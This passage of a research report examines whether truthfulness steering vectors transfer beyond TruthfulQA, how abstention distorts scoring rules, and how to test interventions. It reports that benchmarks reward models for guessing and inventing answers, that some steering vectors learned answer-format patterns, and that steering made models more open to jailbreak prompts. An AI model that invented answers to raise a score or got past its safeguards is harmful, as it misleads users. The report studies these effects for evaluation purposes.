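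No published experiment appears to have shown that a steering vector learned from TruthfulQA captures negation or the other wording clues. A direct test would be to learn ITI's direction from the full benchmark and again from TruthfulQA-476, then compare the two directions on trivia questions. The question also matters for newer methods such as *DISCO* (2025), which learns steering vectors from the revised TruthfulQA.

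There is a simple reason to suspect that it happens. Suppose truth shifts an answer's activations by a vector $t$ and an opening negation shifts them by a vector $n$. With negations opening 25% of true answers and 6% of false ones, the difference between averages that ITI steers along is

$$\Delta\mu = t + (0.25 - 0.06)\,n = t + 0.19\,n$$

so steering would push the model towards negation as well as towards truth. How much this matters depends on how large $n$ is compared with $t$, which nobody seems to have measured. ITI also records activations at the end of the answer, where the effect of its opening word may have faded.

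Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, studied how steering is affected when its training data contains something other than the intended trait. They deliberately corrupted part of the data, then steered three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters towards six behaviours, such as seeking power or wealth. Replacing examples with random text had little effect. Swapping the labels on a share $p$ of the pairs mostly shortens the steering vector, because the difference between the averages is multiplied by $(1-2p)$. With 20% of labels swapped, the vector keeps its direction and 60% of its length, and stronger steering can compensate for the lost length.

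Mixing in examples of another behaviour did more harm, because it turned the vector towards that behaviour and could make the steered model show it. But steering towards the intended behaviour mostly still worked until the corrupted share passed 10 to 20%. If $t$ and $n$ were equally long, the negation in TruthfulQA would correspond to a corrupted share of about 16%, because 0.16/0.84 ≈ 0.19. By that rough comparison, a TruthfulQA vector would still steer towards truth, but with a side effect that might go unnoticed. Anderson and colleagues did not use TruthfulQA or test wording clues, so their work supports the general worry but does not confirm it in this case.

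Steering vectors can also depend on the form of an answer. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, built vectors from questions with options labelled A and B, and made each letter the target answer equally often. On some datasets, steering still worked much better when the target answer was A, and on others when it was B. Where the options were "Yes" and "No", it tended to work better towards "Yes". So balancing the training data may not stop the form of the answer from affecting the result.

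The clearest case of a steering vector that promoted an answer label without improving reasoning comes from a logic task. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct whether a statement followed from a premise or contradicted it. The model always replied that it followed, and so got every contradiction wrong. Applying a steering vector only to the contradictions raised accuracy on them to 100%. Applying it to questions that the model already answered well lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now called valid conclusions contradictions.

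That task is an extreme case because the correct label for a contradiction was always the same. On TruthfulQA, negation is much less reliably tied to the truth. The collapse was also seen in only one small model. A similar vector improved Qwen 9B on the same kind of question, although that model started at only 45.2%.

The most suggestive result on TruthfulQA itself comes from a separate post by Turner and Kurzeja, who trained a vector to make true TruthfulQA options more likely than false ones in Google's Gemini 1.5 models. On an early version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a single training step on one question raised the TruthfulQA score by 10.5 points, while multiple-choice accuracy fell by 0.7 points on Natural Questions and by 1.0 on MMLU. One question can hardly teach a model much about truth, but it might teach it a pattern in the options. Turner and Kurzeja came to suspect that their vectors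 had learned such patterns, though they didn't test which ones. The effect of a single question disappeared on the next version of Gemini 1.5.

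## Declining to answer and the choice of scoring rule

"I have no comment" counts as a truthful reply to any question on TruthfulQA but as a failure on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. An intervention that makes a model decline more often can therefore look like a success on TruthfulQA and a failure on the other two, even if the model behaves the same way on all three.

### One intervention, several scores

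Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 400 correctly and 600 incorrectly. An intervention then makes it decline 250 of them, of which it had previously got 50 right and 200 wrong. That leaves 350 right answers, 400 wrong ones and 250 abstentions. Counting every reply except an abstention as informative, the scores are:

| Scoring rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful (right or declined) | 40% | 60% |
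| Truthful rate × informative rate | 40% | 45% |
| Both truthful and informative, answer by answer | 40% | 35% |
| Accuracy | 40% | 35% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 40% | 46.7% |
| +1 for right, −1 for wrong, 0 for declining | −200 | −50 |

The two ways of calculating true\*informative, in the second and third rows, lead to opposite conclusions about whether the intervention helped. Multiplying the averages gives 60% × 75% = 45%, an improvement, while scoring each answer separately gives 35%, a decline.

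The last rule adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses $k$ points instead, the intervention changes the total by $200k - 50$, which is positive only when $k$ is above 0.25. Someone who can easily check the model's answers might set $k$ lower than that and prefer the original model.

### How much of ITI's gain comes from declining

Li and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by answering "no comment" every time. Strong steering with their method, ITI, pushes models toward that answer. The training data may be partly responsible. "I have no comment" is the reference answer to at least one TruthfulQA question, so the direction that ITI learns probably includes some tendency to decline.

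The effect was largest on Vicuna, where ITI raised truthfulness from 55.6% to 88.6% and true\*informative from 51.5% to 74.0%. Li and colleagues define true\*informative as the product of the truthfulness score and the share of informative answers, so dividing it by truthfulness shows that this share fell from about 93% to 84%. Extra uninformative answers can therefore account for at most about 9 of the 33 points gained in truthfulness.

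The same division works for their other results. The table's last column estimates the share of answers that were both true and informative, assuming that every uninformative answer counted as truthful. Each method applied to LLaMA-7B used 5% of TruthfulQA's questions.

| Model and method | Truthful | True\*informative | Informative (implied) | Both (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 55.6 | 51.5 | 92.6 | 48.2 |
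| Vicuna, ITI | 88.6 | 74.0 | 83.5 | 72.1 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 | 32.5 | 99.4 | 32.1 |
| Alpaca, ITI | 66.6 | 65.1 | 97.7 | 64.3 |
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6 | 30.5 | 96.5 | 28.1 |
| LLaMA-7B, ITI | 49.1 | 43.5 | 88.6 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B, few-shot prompting | 49.5 | 49.5 | 100 | 49.5 |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuning | 47.1 | 36.1 | 76.6 | 23.7 |

ITI still shows clear gains on TruthfulQA when declined answers are taken into account. Alpaca became twice as truthful and declined to answer hardly any more often, and even Vicuna gave many more answers that were both true and informative.

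Fine-tuning looks more like the 1,000-question example. It raised truthfulness by 15.5 points and true\*informative by 5.6, but the implied share of answers that were both true and informative fell by about 4 points. That fall depends on the last column's assumption that all uninformative answers were true. If some were false, the actual share would be higher.

The scoring rule can also change which version of a method looks best. When Li and colleagues steered individual activations instead of whole attention heads, LLaMA-7B's truthfulness reached 55.3%, compared with 45.1% for ordinary ITI. But this version's true\*informative score was lower, at 39.2% against 42.3%, because it declined to answer far more often and about 29% of its answers were uninformative.

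The usual tests of whether steering transfers only have the model rank supplied answers, so they can't detect whether steering makes it decline to answer. When Vicuna has to write its own answers to trivia questions, steering might make it reply "I have no comment" to some questions it would otherwise have answered correctly.

### Varying the strength and declining when unsure

LITO deliberately includes declining to answer in its method. In *Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression*, Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat needed different steering strengths to answer different questions from Natural Questions correctly. For some questions, such as which flag is red with a gold star, no strength worked.

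LITO therefore steers the model at five strengths and collects an answer at each. It averages the model's last-layer activations over the words of each answer and feeds the five averages, in order of strength, to a small recurrent network. The network estimates how likely each answer is to be correct. Among the answers with an estimated chance above 50%, LITO returns the one the model gave the highest probability per token. If there are none, it returns "I have no comment".

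To score the results, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues take the geometric mean of truthfulness (right or declined) and accuracy:

$$\text{TA} = \sqrt{\text{truthfulness} \times \text{accuracy}}$$

A model that declines every question scores zero, but declining some questions can still raise the score substantially. In the 1,000-question example, the score rises from 40% to 45.8% even though accuracy falls. A model that answers everything and gets 12.2% right scores 12.2%. If it kept those right answers and declined every other question, it would score 34.9%.

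The table averages the published scores for the three larger models, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-2-13B-Chat and Vicuna-7B. The ITI column uses whichever of the five strengths scored best on the test. The next two columns use simpler ways of choosing among the five answers those strengths produce. One always takes the answer the model is most confident in, and the other does the same but declines to answer if that confidence is below 0.6.

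| Benchmark | Unsteered | ITI, best strength | Most confident | Most confident or decline | LITO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 30.6 | 32.0 | 31.6 | 35.8 | 38.8 |
| TriviaQA | 71.3 | 71.7 | 72.7 | 73.4 | 74.2 |
| SciQ | 66.2 | 66.5 | 65.3 | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.9 | 48.1 | 47.9 | 47.8 | 49.6 |

On Natural Questions, where these models make the most mistakes, letting the most-confident rule decline to answer adds about 4 points, while steering at the best fixed strength adds little more than 1. Much of LITO's gain there probably comes from declining too. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that LITO trades some accuracy for truthfulness, though its accuracy stayed within 5% of ITI's in 16 of 20 experiments. The largest average gains, 12.0 and 14.4 points, were for two much weaker GPT-2 models, which had many wrong answers to replace with abstentions.

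These scores don't measure transfer, because Fatahi Bayat and colleagues learned the steering directions separately for each dataset. They also used the probe weights as directions, which Li and colleagues had found to steer less well than the difference between averages.

In a separate experiment, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues trained LITO on each dataset and tested it on the others. Training on TriviaQA worked nearly as well as training on the test dataset itself, but training on TruthfulQA transferred only to a limited extent. They suggest that TriviaQA's broad coverage helped.

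Another possible reason is the amount of training data, since LITO's network was trained on 408 questions from TruthfulQA and about 3,000 from each of the other datasets. The answer format may also matter, because TruthfulQA calls for full sentences and the others need only a phrase. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. It is also unclear from the description whether the steering directions were transferred between datasets or only the network that chooses among the answers.

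### Why accuracy rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary benchmarks encourage models to make things up. For example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

They suppose that a model assigns probability $p$ to its best guess being right. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, the expected score is $p$ for guessing and 0 for declining. Guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero, even at 1 in 365, so a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that declines.

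Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA and SWE-bench, give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but an honest "I don't know" may still score lower under its rubric than a fair answer that contains an invented detail.

They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question. The model should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score for answering is then

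$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. At a threshold of 50% the penalty is 1 point, and at 90% it is 9. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3.) In the 1,000-question example, 20% of the declined answers would have been right, so declining them pays off at any threshold above 20%.

The algebra is sound, but it describes how a model should answer to maximise its score. It doesn't show that scoring is the main reason released models guess. Kalai and colleagues also give a separate reason why a model might be wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model that has had only its initial training to invent answers for at least 20% of birthdays. A better scoring rule can't teach the model those birthdays, but it can make "I don't know" score higher than a guess.

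SimpleQA partly addresses this by separating wrong answers from questions the model did not attempt. Wei and colleagues describe the ideal model as one that gets as many questions right as possible and doesn't attempt those it isn't confident about. Under the grading instructions that Haas and colleagues wrote for SimpleQA Verified, a hedged answer still counts as an attempt, so "I'm not sure, but I think it's X" is wrong if X is wrong. A list of possible answers counts as not attempted unless the model settles on one.

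The usual headline score for both versions is F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempted ones. With $N$ questions, $A$ attempts and $c$ correct answers, it simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{N + A}$$

One more attempt adds 1 to the denominator of F1 and, on average, $2p$ to the numerator, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is correct. The attempt therefore raises the expected score whenever $p$ is more than half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 50% gains on average by guessing whenever its answer has more than a 25% chance of being correct. F1 discourages guesses that are very unlikely to be correct, but it still rewards many answers that are more likely wrong than right. In the 1,000-question example, F1 is 40% both before and after the intervention.

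Training can produce almost exactly this pattern. After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a small reward for declining to answer, it gave far fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA but also slightly fewer correct ones. The training failed to transfer to SimpleQA when measured by accuracy, and F1 stayed at 3.1%. If each wrong answer loses a point, the total per 100 questions improves from about −68 to −11.

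### Right and wrong answers in released models

Comparing commercial models shows whether those that know more also give fewer false answers, but not how a truthfulness intervention would affect them.

The following table uses Haas and colleagues' SimpleQA Verified results, published in September 2025, with wrong answers calculated from the share of questions attempted. All figures are percentages except the last column, which is right answers minus wrong ones.

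| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | F1 | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 55.6 | +11.7 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 52.3 | +7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 62.6 | 3.0 | 34.9 | −28.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 28.3 | +2.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3 | 23.1 | 59.6 | 24.6 | −5.8 |
| o4-mini | 23.0 | 73.5 | 3.5 | 23.4 | −50.5 |

Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, accuracy rose and false answers fell, largely because both models attempted nearly every question, so each additional right answer meant one fewer wrong one. At the bottom of the table, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini got fewer questions right than its o4-mini but gave less than a third as many wrong answers. Their F1 scores are within about a point of each other, although people using them would notice a large difference. GPT-5 Mini also shows that, despite the incentive Kalai and colleagues describe,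 a developer can release a model that often declines to answer.

Claude Opus 4 ranks below GPT-4o on F1 but far above it when each wrong answer loses a point. With a 3-point penalty, which corresponds to a 75% confidence threshold, it would score highest of the 13 models that Haas and colleagues tested, though all 13 would score below zero. Nobody had told the models about such a penalty, so they had no reason to be that cautious. Willingness to answer also depends on the prompt, since refusal rates on this benchmark changed when Epoch AI told models to guess.

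*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) builds the one-point penalty into its main score. The benchmark, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Models are prompted to answer only if they are confident. The score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A model that declined every question would therefore get 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested in November 2025.

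Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and Grok 4 were more accurate, at 39%. They differed in hallucination rate, which Jackson and colleagues define as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. The rate was 81% for GPT-5 and 64% for Grok 4. GPT-5 therefore answered about 49% of all questions wrongly (81% of the 61% it did not get right), giving it an index of about −10.

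Claude 4.5 Haiku answered far fewer questions correctly (16%), but its hallucination rate was 26%, which gives it an index of about −6, ahead of GPT-5. However, the hallucination rate can be misleading on its own, since a model that got 95% of questions right and the other 5% wrong would have a rate of 100%.

Jackson and colleagues also compared the index with their firm's general measure of capability, which combines ten other tests. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on general capability and badly on the index. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, did the opposite. A more capable model may be able to answer more questions correctly and still be poor at declining the ones it would get wrong.

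*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on recalling facts from memory, using a search tool, answering from a supplied document and answering questions about images. Gemini 3 Pro beat its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 13 points on recall and 20 on search. On supplied documents, it scored 69.0% to its predecessor's 74.2%, a larger gap than the margins of error would explain. OpenAI's o3 came fourth on recall and second from last on documents.

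Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between published scores is about 0.28 for recall and documents, and 0.23 for recall and search. With so few models, neither correlation is clearly different from zero. The scores count only accurate answers, so they don't distinguish wrong answers from refusals. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% on recall but 73.2% with search. Frequent refusals may explain part of that gap, but the accuracy scores can't confirm it.

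The results from these three benchmarks date from September to December 2025, and developers have released stronger models since. Among the tested models that attempted nearly every question, higher accuracy went with fewer false answers, but among those that differed in how readily they declined to answer, accuracy was a poor predictor of the number of false answers.

### How far TruthfulQA follows general capability

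Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond how capable a model is. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks, including MMLU and school mathematics, and calculated the single weighted combination that best captured the differences between the models. They used this combination, which accounted for about 71% of the variation, as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models once by capability and once by MC1, TruthfulQA's single-answer multiple-choice score.

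The rank correlation was 81.2%, almost the same as the 81.5% correlation between the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. For 27 base models, which have not had chat training, it was 69.7%, still slightly higher than the average correlation of 67.5% between pairs of general benchmarks for chat models. TruthfulQA scores also rose with the computing power used in training. Ren and colleagues conclude that, for chat models, TruthfulQA essentially measures accuracy under a new name.

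This reverses the pattern that Lin and colleagues found in 2021, when larger models were less truthful. The models are different, and so is the task, since the 2021 result was mainly about written answers and MC1 only tests how models rank supplied ones. MC1 also gives no general credit for declining, so the correlation is weak evidence of how often a model would decline when writing freely.

Models with high TruthfulQA scores also tend to do well on knowledge tests, but this correlation does not show that raising a model's TruthfulQA score would raise its other scores. Ren and colleagues compared models that differed in size, training data and other factors that can raise both scores together, and steering leaves most of these factors unchanged. When Skifstad and colleagues steered Qwen-2.5-32B, for example, its TruthfulQA score rose and its MMLU score fell. MMLU was one of the benchmarks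 used for the capability score, so the effect of steering this model was the opposite of the trend across models.

Ren and colleagues describe a similar problem with calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its chance of being right. The Brier score, a common measure, can be useful for comparing calibration methods on the same model, but across chat models it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, so ranking models by it mostly ranks them by accuracy. The root-mean-square calibration error compares confidence with accuracy more directly, and its correlation with accuracy was only 20.1%. Knowing when to decline depends on this kind of calibration, which these results suggest doesn't automatically improve as models become more accurate.

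## How to test for transfer before adopting a method

A company can't tell from published results whether a steering vector fitted on TruthfulQA will improve its own chatbot. Most transfer tests of steering covered a single model and only had it rank supplied answers, and results from one model often don't hold for another. Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa and two other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, and many of the models didn't improve. The company therefore needs to run its own test on the model it plans to use.

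Official guidance covers parts of such a test. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST, presents a draft guide to choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives more detailed advice on running them. Nine countries and the European Union produced it for outside evaluators. It does not cover how to interpret results, so a company still has to work out for itself what would count as transfer.

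### State the claim and the smallest useful gain

The International Network advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, because the definition limits what they can claim afterwards. For a transfer test, a usable claim specifies the model, the intervention, the source benchmark and the expected result. For example, testers might claim that a vector fitted on TruthfulQA will make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer more closed-book questions correctly. If they claim only that the model will become "more truthful", they could later count a higher MC2 score, fewer wrong answers or more abstentions as success.

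They also need to set the smallest gain worth having. If the chatbot gets 10,000 factual questions a day, a gain of one percentage point means 100 more correct answers, and the company has to decide whether that justifies maintaining a modified model. It should decide before seeing any results, so that nobody is tempted to lower the threshold to fit them. The International Network considers it best practice to preregister experiments, which means documenting and reviewing the plans, along with a draft of the report, before work on the model begins.

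### Freeze the settings on the source benchmark

The testers then fit the intervention on the source benchmark and fix the vector, its strength, the layers or heads, the prompt, the decoding settings and the grader, much as Li and colleagues did for ITI. If they adjust any of these on the target benchmark, as Chuang and colleagues did with DoLa's layers, they measure how well the method can be tuned to that benchmark.

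The International Network lists tuning on the same questions that produce the final score among the "most common and consequential mistakes" in trying to get a model's best performance. As a starting point, it suggests setting aside two to five questions for inspecting the model's behaviour by hand, 70 to 80% for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score. In a transfer test, the tuning questions come from the source benchmark, so the whole target benchmark can be used for the final score. Testers may still use a few target questions to check that the grader can read the answers, provided they exclude those questions from the score.

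Freezing every setting can hide a useful steering direction if its best strength differs between benchmarks. Testers can check for this by retuning only the strength, on target benchmark questions kept out of the final test, and reporting that result separately. If steering helps only after retuning, the method is useful only to people who have labelled questions like the ones they want the model to answer better.

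### Choose targets that differ from the source

A target that resembles TruthfulQA too closely would reward the same habits. Targets should therefore differ from it in topic, in who wrote the questions, in answer format and in why models get them wrong. These five would cover most of the differences:

| Target | Who wrote the questions | Answer format | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Quiz enthusiasts | Short written answer | Many facts that models have stored |
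| Natural Questions | People using Google | Short written answer | Questions nobody designed to mislead |
| SimpleQA Verified | Trainers hired by OpenAI | Short written answer or abstention | Obscure facts that small models often lack |
| MMLU | Exam writers | Four options | Academic and professional knowledge |
| The reversed-clue set by Namjoo and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | One true and one false answer | Misconceptions whose wording clues point the wrong way |

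The model also needs room to improve. A small model's failure on SimpleQA is weak evidence about whether the method could help with facts the model has stored. A model that already answers nearly everything correctly can't gain much. At least one target benchmark should include a good number of questions that the model gets wrong even though it has stored the answers.

Public questions may have appeared in the model's training data, so the company should add a private set drawn from its users' questions. NIST is also starting to test models on hidden data, but according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme will begin with models that process images as well as text.

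### Score written answers and count abstentions

Multiple-choice tests take few resources to run and show whether the intervention changes the model's preferences among the listed answers, but the chatbot's users will read written answers. Results on the two can differ completely, as they did when Simhi and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B, so the testers should score both multiple-choice and written answers on every target that allows it.

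If another language model grades the written answers, people need to check a representative sample of its verdicts. They should check answers from before and after the intervention separately, without knowing which is which. Otherwise, a grader biased toward the new style of answer could create or inflate a gain, as may have happened to Yang and colleagues.

The results should list right, wrong and declined answers separately, split by whether the unchanged model knew the fact. The table gives an example with invented numbers for 2,000 questions.

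| Questions | Version | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 known facts | Unchanged | 800 | 80 | 20 |
| 900 known facts | Steered | 838 | 37 | 25 |
| 1,100 unknown facts | Unchanged | 100 | 900 | 100 |
| 1,100 unknown facts | Steered | 92 | 780 | 228 |
| All 2,000 | Unchanged | 900 | 980 | 120 |
| All 2,000 | Steered | 930 | 817 | 253 |

Accuracy rises from 45% to 46.5%, entirely because of facts the model knew. Wrong answers fall by 163, but extra abstentions account for 133 of that drop, nearly all on facts the model didn't know. Someone who saw only the drop in wrong answers would greatly overestimate how much the model's recall had improved.

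The testers sort the questions by sampling several answers from the unchanged model, as in the WACK method. They need a separate set of answers for scoring, because a model sometimes gets a question right by luck. If that lucky answer both labels the fact as known and counts as the "before" score, the model will seem to get worse on known facts even when nothing has changed.

### Compare the intervention with simpler changes

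The baseline is the unchanged model, run with the same prompt and grader. Three other comparisons help show why a score changed and whether a simpler method would do as well.

Adding a random vector of the same length at the same places shows how much of the gain comes from disturbing the model in any direction. One random vector might help by chance, so the testers should try at least five. Equal length doesn't guarantee an equal disturbance, because activations vary more along some directions than others. The testers could match a second set of random vectors by their effect on neutral text, as Sadeghi and Becker did with their directions. Other interventions need equivalent controls. For fine-tuning, the testers could train on the same data with shuffled labels, and for DoLa they could keep the scoring but remove the contrast, as Da Silva and colleagues did.

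A good prompt is the main competitor to steering. It needs no access to the model's internals, and few-shot prompting beat ITI on TruthfulQA itself. Testers should put as much effort into the prompt as into the vector, and choose both on the source benchmark.

The last comparison is between the steered model and an unchanged model made to decline equally often. In the example above, the unchanged model would decline another 133 questions, starting with the answers it was least confident about. If 25 of those answers were right, it would be left with 875 right and 872 wrong, while the steered model has 930 right and 817 wrong. Steering would then have done more than make the model cautious.

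This control matters most when accuracy doesn't rise. If the steered model had given 870 right and 877 wrong answers, it would still have given over 100 fewer wrong answers than the unchanged model, but declining the least confident answers would have worked slightly better. Matching the abstention rates also removes the need to decide how heavily to penalise a wrong answer, because with equal numbers of abstentions, the version with more right answers always has fewer wrong ones.

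### Compare the same questions before and after

Both versions of the model answer the same questions, so the analysis should use the questions on which the result changed. Suppose that, of the 2,000 questions in the example, 90 go from wrong to right and 60 from right to wrong, with abstentions counted as wrong. The other 1,850 have no effect on the net gain. With $b$ for the improvements, $c$ for the losses and $n$ for the number of questions, the gain is

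$$\Delta = \frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{90-60}{2000} = 1.5 \text{ points}$$

Its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{150 - 0.45}}{2000} \approx 0.61 \text{ points}$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gain, from about 0.3 to 2.7 points. If the testers had only the two accuracies and treated them as independent, the standard error would be about 1.6 points and the interval would run from −1.6 to 4.6. Keeping the result for each question makes the test much more precise without requiring more questions.

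The interval excludes zero, so the gain is probably real. But if the smallest useful gain is 1 point, the test is inconclusive, because the true gain could be 0.3 or 2.7. An interval entirely above 1 would support adoption, and one entirely below 1 would count against it.

More questions would narrow the interval. If answers kept changing at the same rates, about 11,500 questions would raise its lower end to 1 point. But a new test could easily produce a lower estimate, so it would need about 23,500 questions to have an 80% chance of putting the lower end at 1 point or above. TriviaQA is large enough for that. SimpleQA Verified has only 1,000 questions, so a true gain would have to be about 2.4 points for the test to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from zero. Testers should do this calculation, called a power analysis, before they choose their benchmarks.

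These formulas assume that the questions are independent, but the original SimpleQA has many questions about Colombian municipalities, and steering might help with most of them or none. Testers can handle such groups by adding up the changes within each group and calculating the standard error from the group totals. NIST has also tested a more elaborate approach, generalised linear mixed models, on 22 models and three benchmarks. This approach can estimate the difficulty of each question as well as the accuracy of each model.

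### Correct for testing several benchmarks

If a method has no effect and is tested on four independent target benchmarks, the chance that at least one 95% interval excludes zero is $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19%. A company that adopts a method whenever any benchmark shows an improvement will therefore sometimes adopt a useless one.

The Holm correction reduces this risk. It uses p-values, each of which is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the intervention had no effect. The p-value for the 1.5-point gain is about 0.014. With four benchmarks, the testers sort the p-values and compare the smallest with 0.05/4 = 0.0125, the next with 0.05/3 ≈ 0.017, then 0.025 and finally 0.05. They stop at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

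If the four p-values were 0.003, 0.014, 0.20 and 0.60, the first two would pass, and the 1.5-point gain would count. If 0.014 were the smallest of the four, all four would fail.

The correction applies to claims that the method helps on at least one of several benchmarks. A company that requires a gain on every benchmark doesn't need it, because a useless method is very unlikely to pass all four tests by chance.

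### Fit on several datasets and hold one out

A vector fitted only on TruthfulQA may fail to transfer because TruthfulQA is too narrow a source. Testers can use leave-one-dataset-out testing to check whether a broader source would work. With four datasets, they fit the method on three, test it on the fourth, and repeat until each dataset has been held out once.

*Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (Mi, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) applied this procedure to hallucination detectors, which predict whether a model's answer is false. One of them, SAPLMA, is a small network that reads the model's activations at the end of the answer. The paper's own method, LaaB, also asks the model whether its answer is correct and trains a second detector to predict whether that verdict can be trusted. LaaB trains the two detectors together and penalizes them when their conclusions conflict.

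The table shows macro F1 scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Macro F1 averages a detector's F1 on true answers and its F1 on false ones, so random guessing scores about 50 or slightly less.

| Test dataset | SAPLMA, trained on the same dataset | SAPLMA, trained on the other three | With LaaB, trained on the same dataset | With LaaB, trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.1 | 73.9 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
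| MMLU | 70.0 | 56.2 | 71.8 | 59.3 |
| Natural Questions | 73.0 | 65.8 | 73.1 | 68.3 |
| HaluEval | 75.7 | 67.5 | 77.2 | 70.3 |

SAPLMA lost only 3 points on TriviaQA but nearly 14 on MMLU. This is probably because the detector tested on TriviaQA had trained on Natural Questions, which also has short factual answers, whereas nothing in training resembled MMLU's exam questions. A test on a new kind of question should therefore hold out similar datasets together.

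LaaB still outperformed SAPLMA when the detectors were trained on datasets other than the test dataset. Its average lead was 3.2 points, compared with 1.3 points when they were trained on the test dataset. A company should want this kind of comparison because it shows whether the better method is still better on unfamiliar questions.

Mi and colleagues tested detectors, not interventions, and a direction that detects false answers well can steer a model badly. To test an intervention, testers would refit the vector and retune its strength on each combination of three of the four datasets, then measure the model's written answers on the remaining one. If they try several methods this way and keep the best, they also need a fresh benchmark for the final score, because they used the held-out datasets to choose the method.

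### Check for side effects

An intervention can make factual answers better and something else worse. Goyal and Daumé propose three checks:

- **General ability:** whether the model still writes fluently and does well on unrelated tasks, such as mathematics.
- **Related behaviour:** whether the model keeps good habits close to the one that the intervention changes.
- **Related behaviour under changed conditions:** whether those habits survive distracting, misleading or hostile prompts.

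Of the twelve earlier steering studies and benchmarks they reviewed, most had checked general ability, two had at least partly checked related behaviour, and none had checked it under changed conditions. Some had tested whether the intended effect carried over to new data, but a method can keep its gain on new data and still cause side effects there that it didn't cause on the original data.

Goyal and Daumé's experiments show why one check isn't enough. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to follow supplied documents, one of their five methods lowered its MMLU accuracy by 27 points, which a test of general ability would catch. The other four changed it by 7 points or less, and only the distractor passages revealed the damage that all five had done. In a separate experiment, they steered models to stop refusing harmless requests. The models mostly still refused plainly harmful ones, but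 every method made all four models more vulnerable to prompts written to get around their safeguards.

For a truthfulness intervention, related behaviours include declining to answer when unsure, following a reliable document, disagreeing with a mistaken user and refusing harmful requests. Testers can change the conditions by adding an irrelevant passage or having the user insist on a wrong answer.

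A method may reduce accuracy even when a test finds no statistically significant loss. Goyal and Daumé used 500 questions per test, and a 5-point fall in one model's closed-book accuracy does not appear to have been significant. The company should decide how large a loss it could accept and check that the confidence interval for the change in accuracy rules out a larger one.

#### SteeringSafety

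Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) measured side effects more widely in *SteeringSafety*, using five steering methods, three main models and 18 datasets. They steered models against two kinds of hallucination. The first is contradicting or misusing a supplied text, and the second is giving false answers to Wikipedia-based questions without a supplied text, which is close to closed-book question answering. Steering had almost no effect on the second kind in Gemma-2-2B and the Qwen models, but two methods improved Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by roughly half.

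PCA reduced hallucination on the questions with a supplied text too, but CAA increased it. A company that tested only closed-book questions would have had little reason to prefer one method over the other.

Siu and colleagues summarised side effects with an "entanglement" score. They squared the change on each dataset that the steering wasn't aimed at, averaged the squares and took the square root. Changes of +6, −6 and 0 points would give a score of about 4.9. Because squaring removes the sign, the score measures the size of the side effects but not whether they were improvements or losses.

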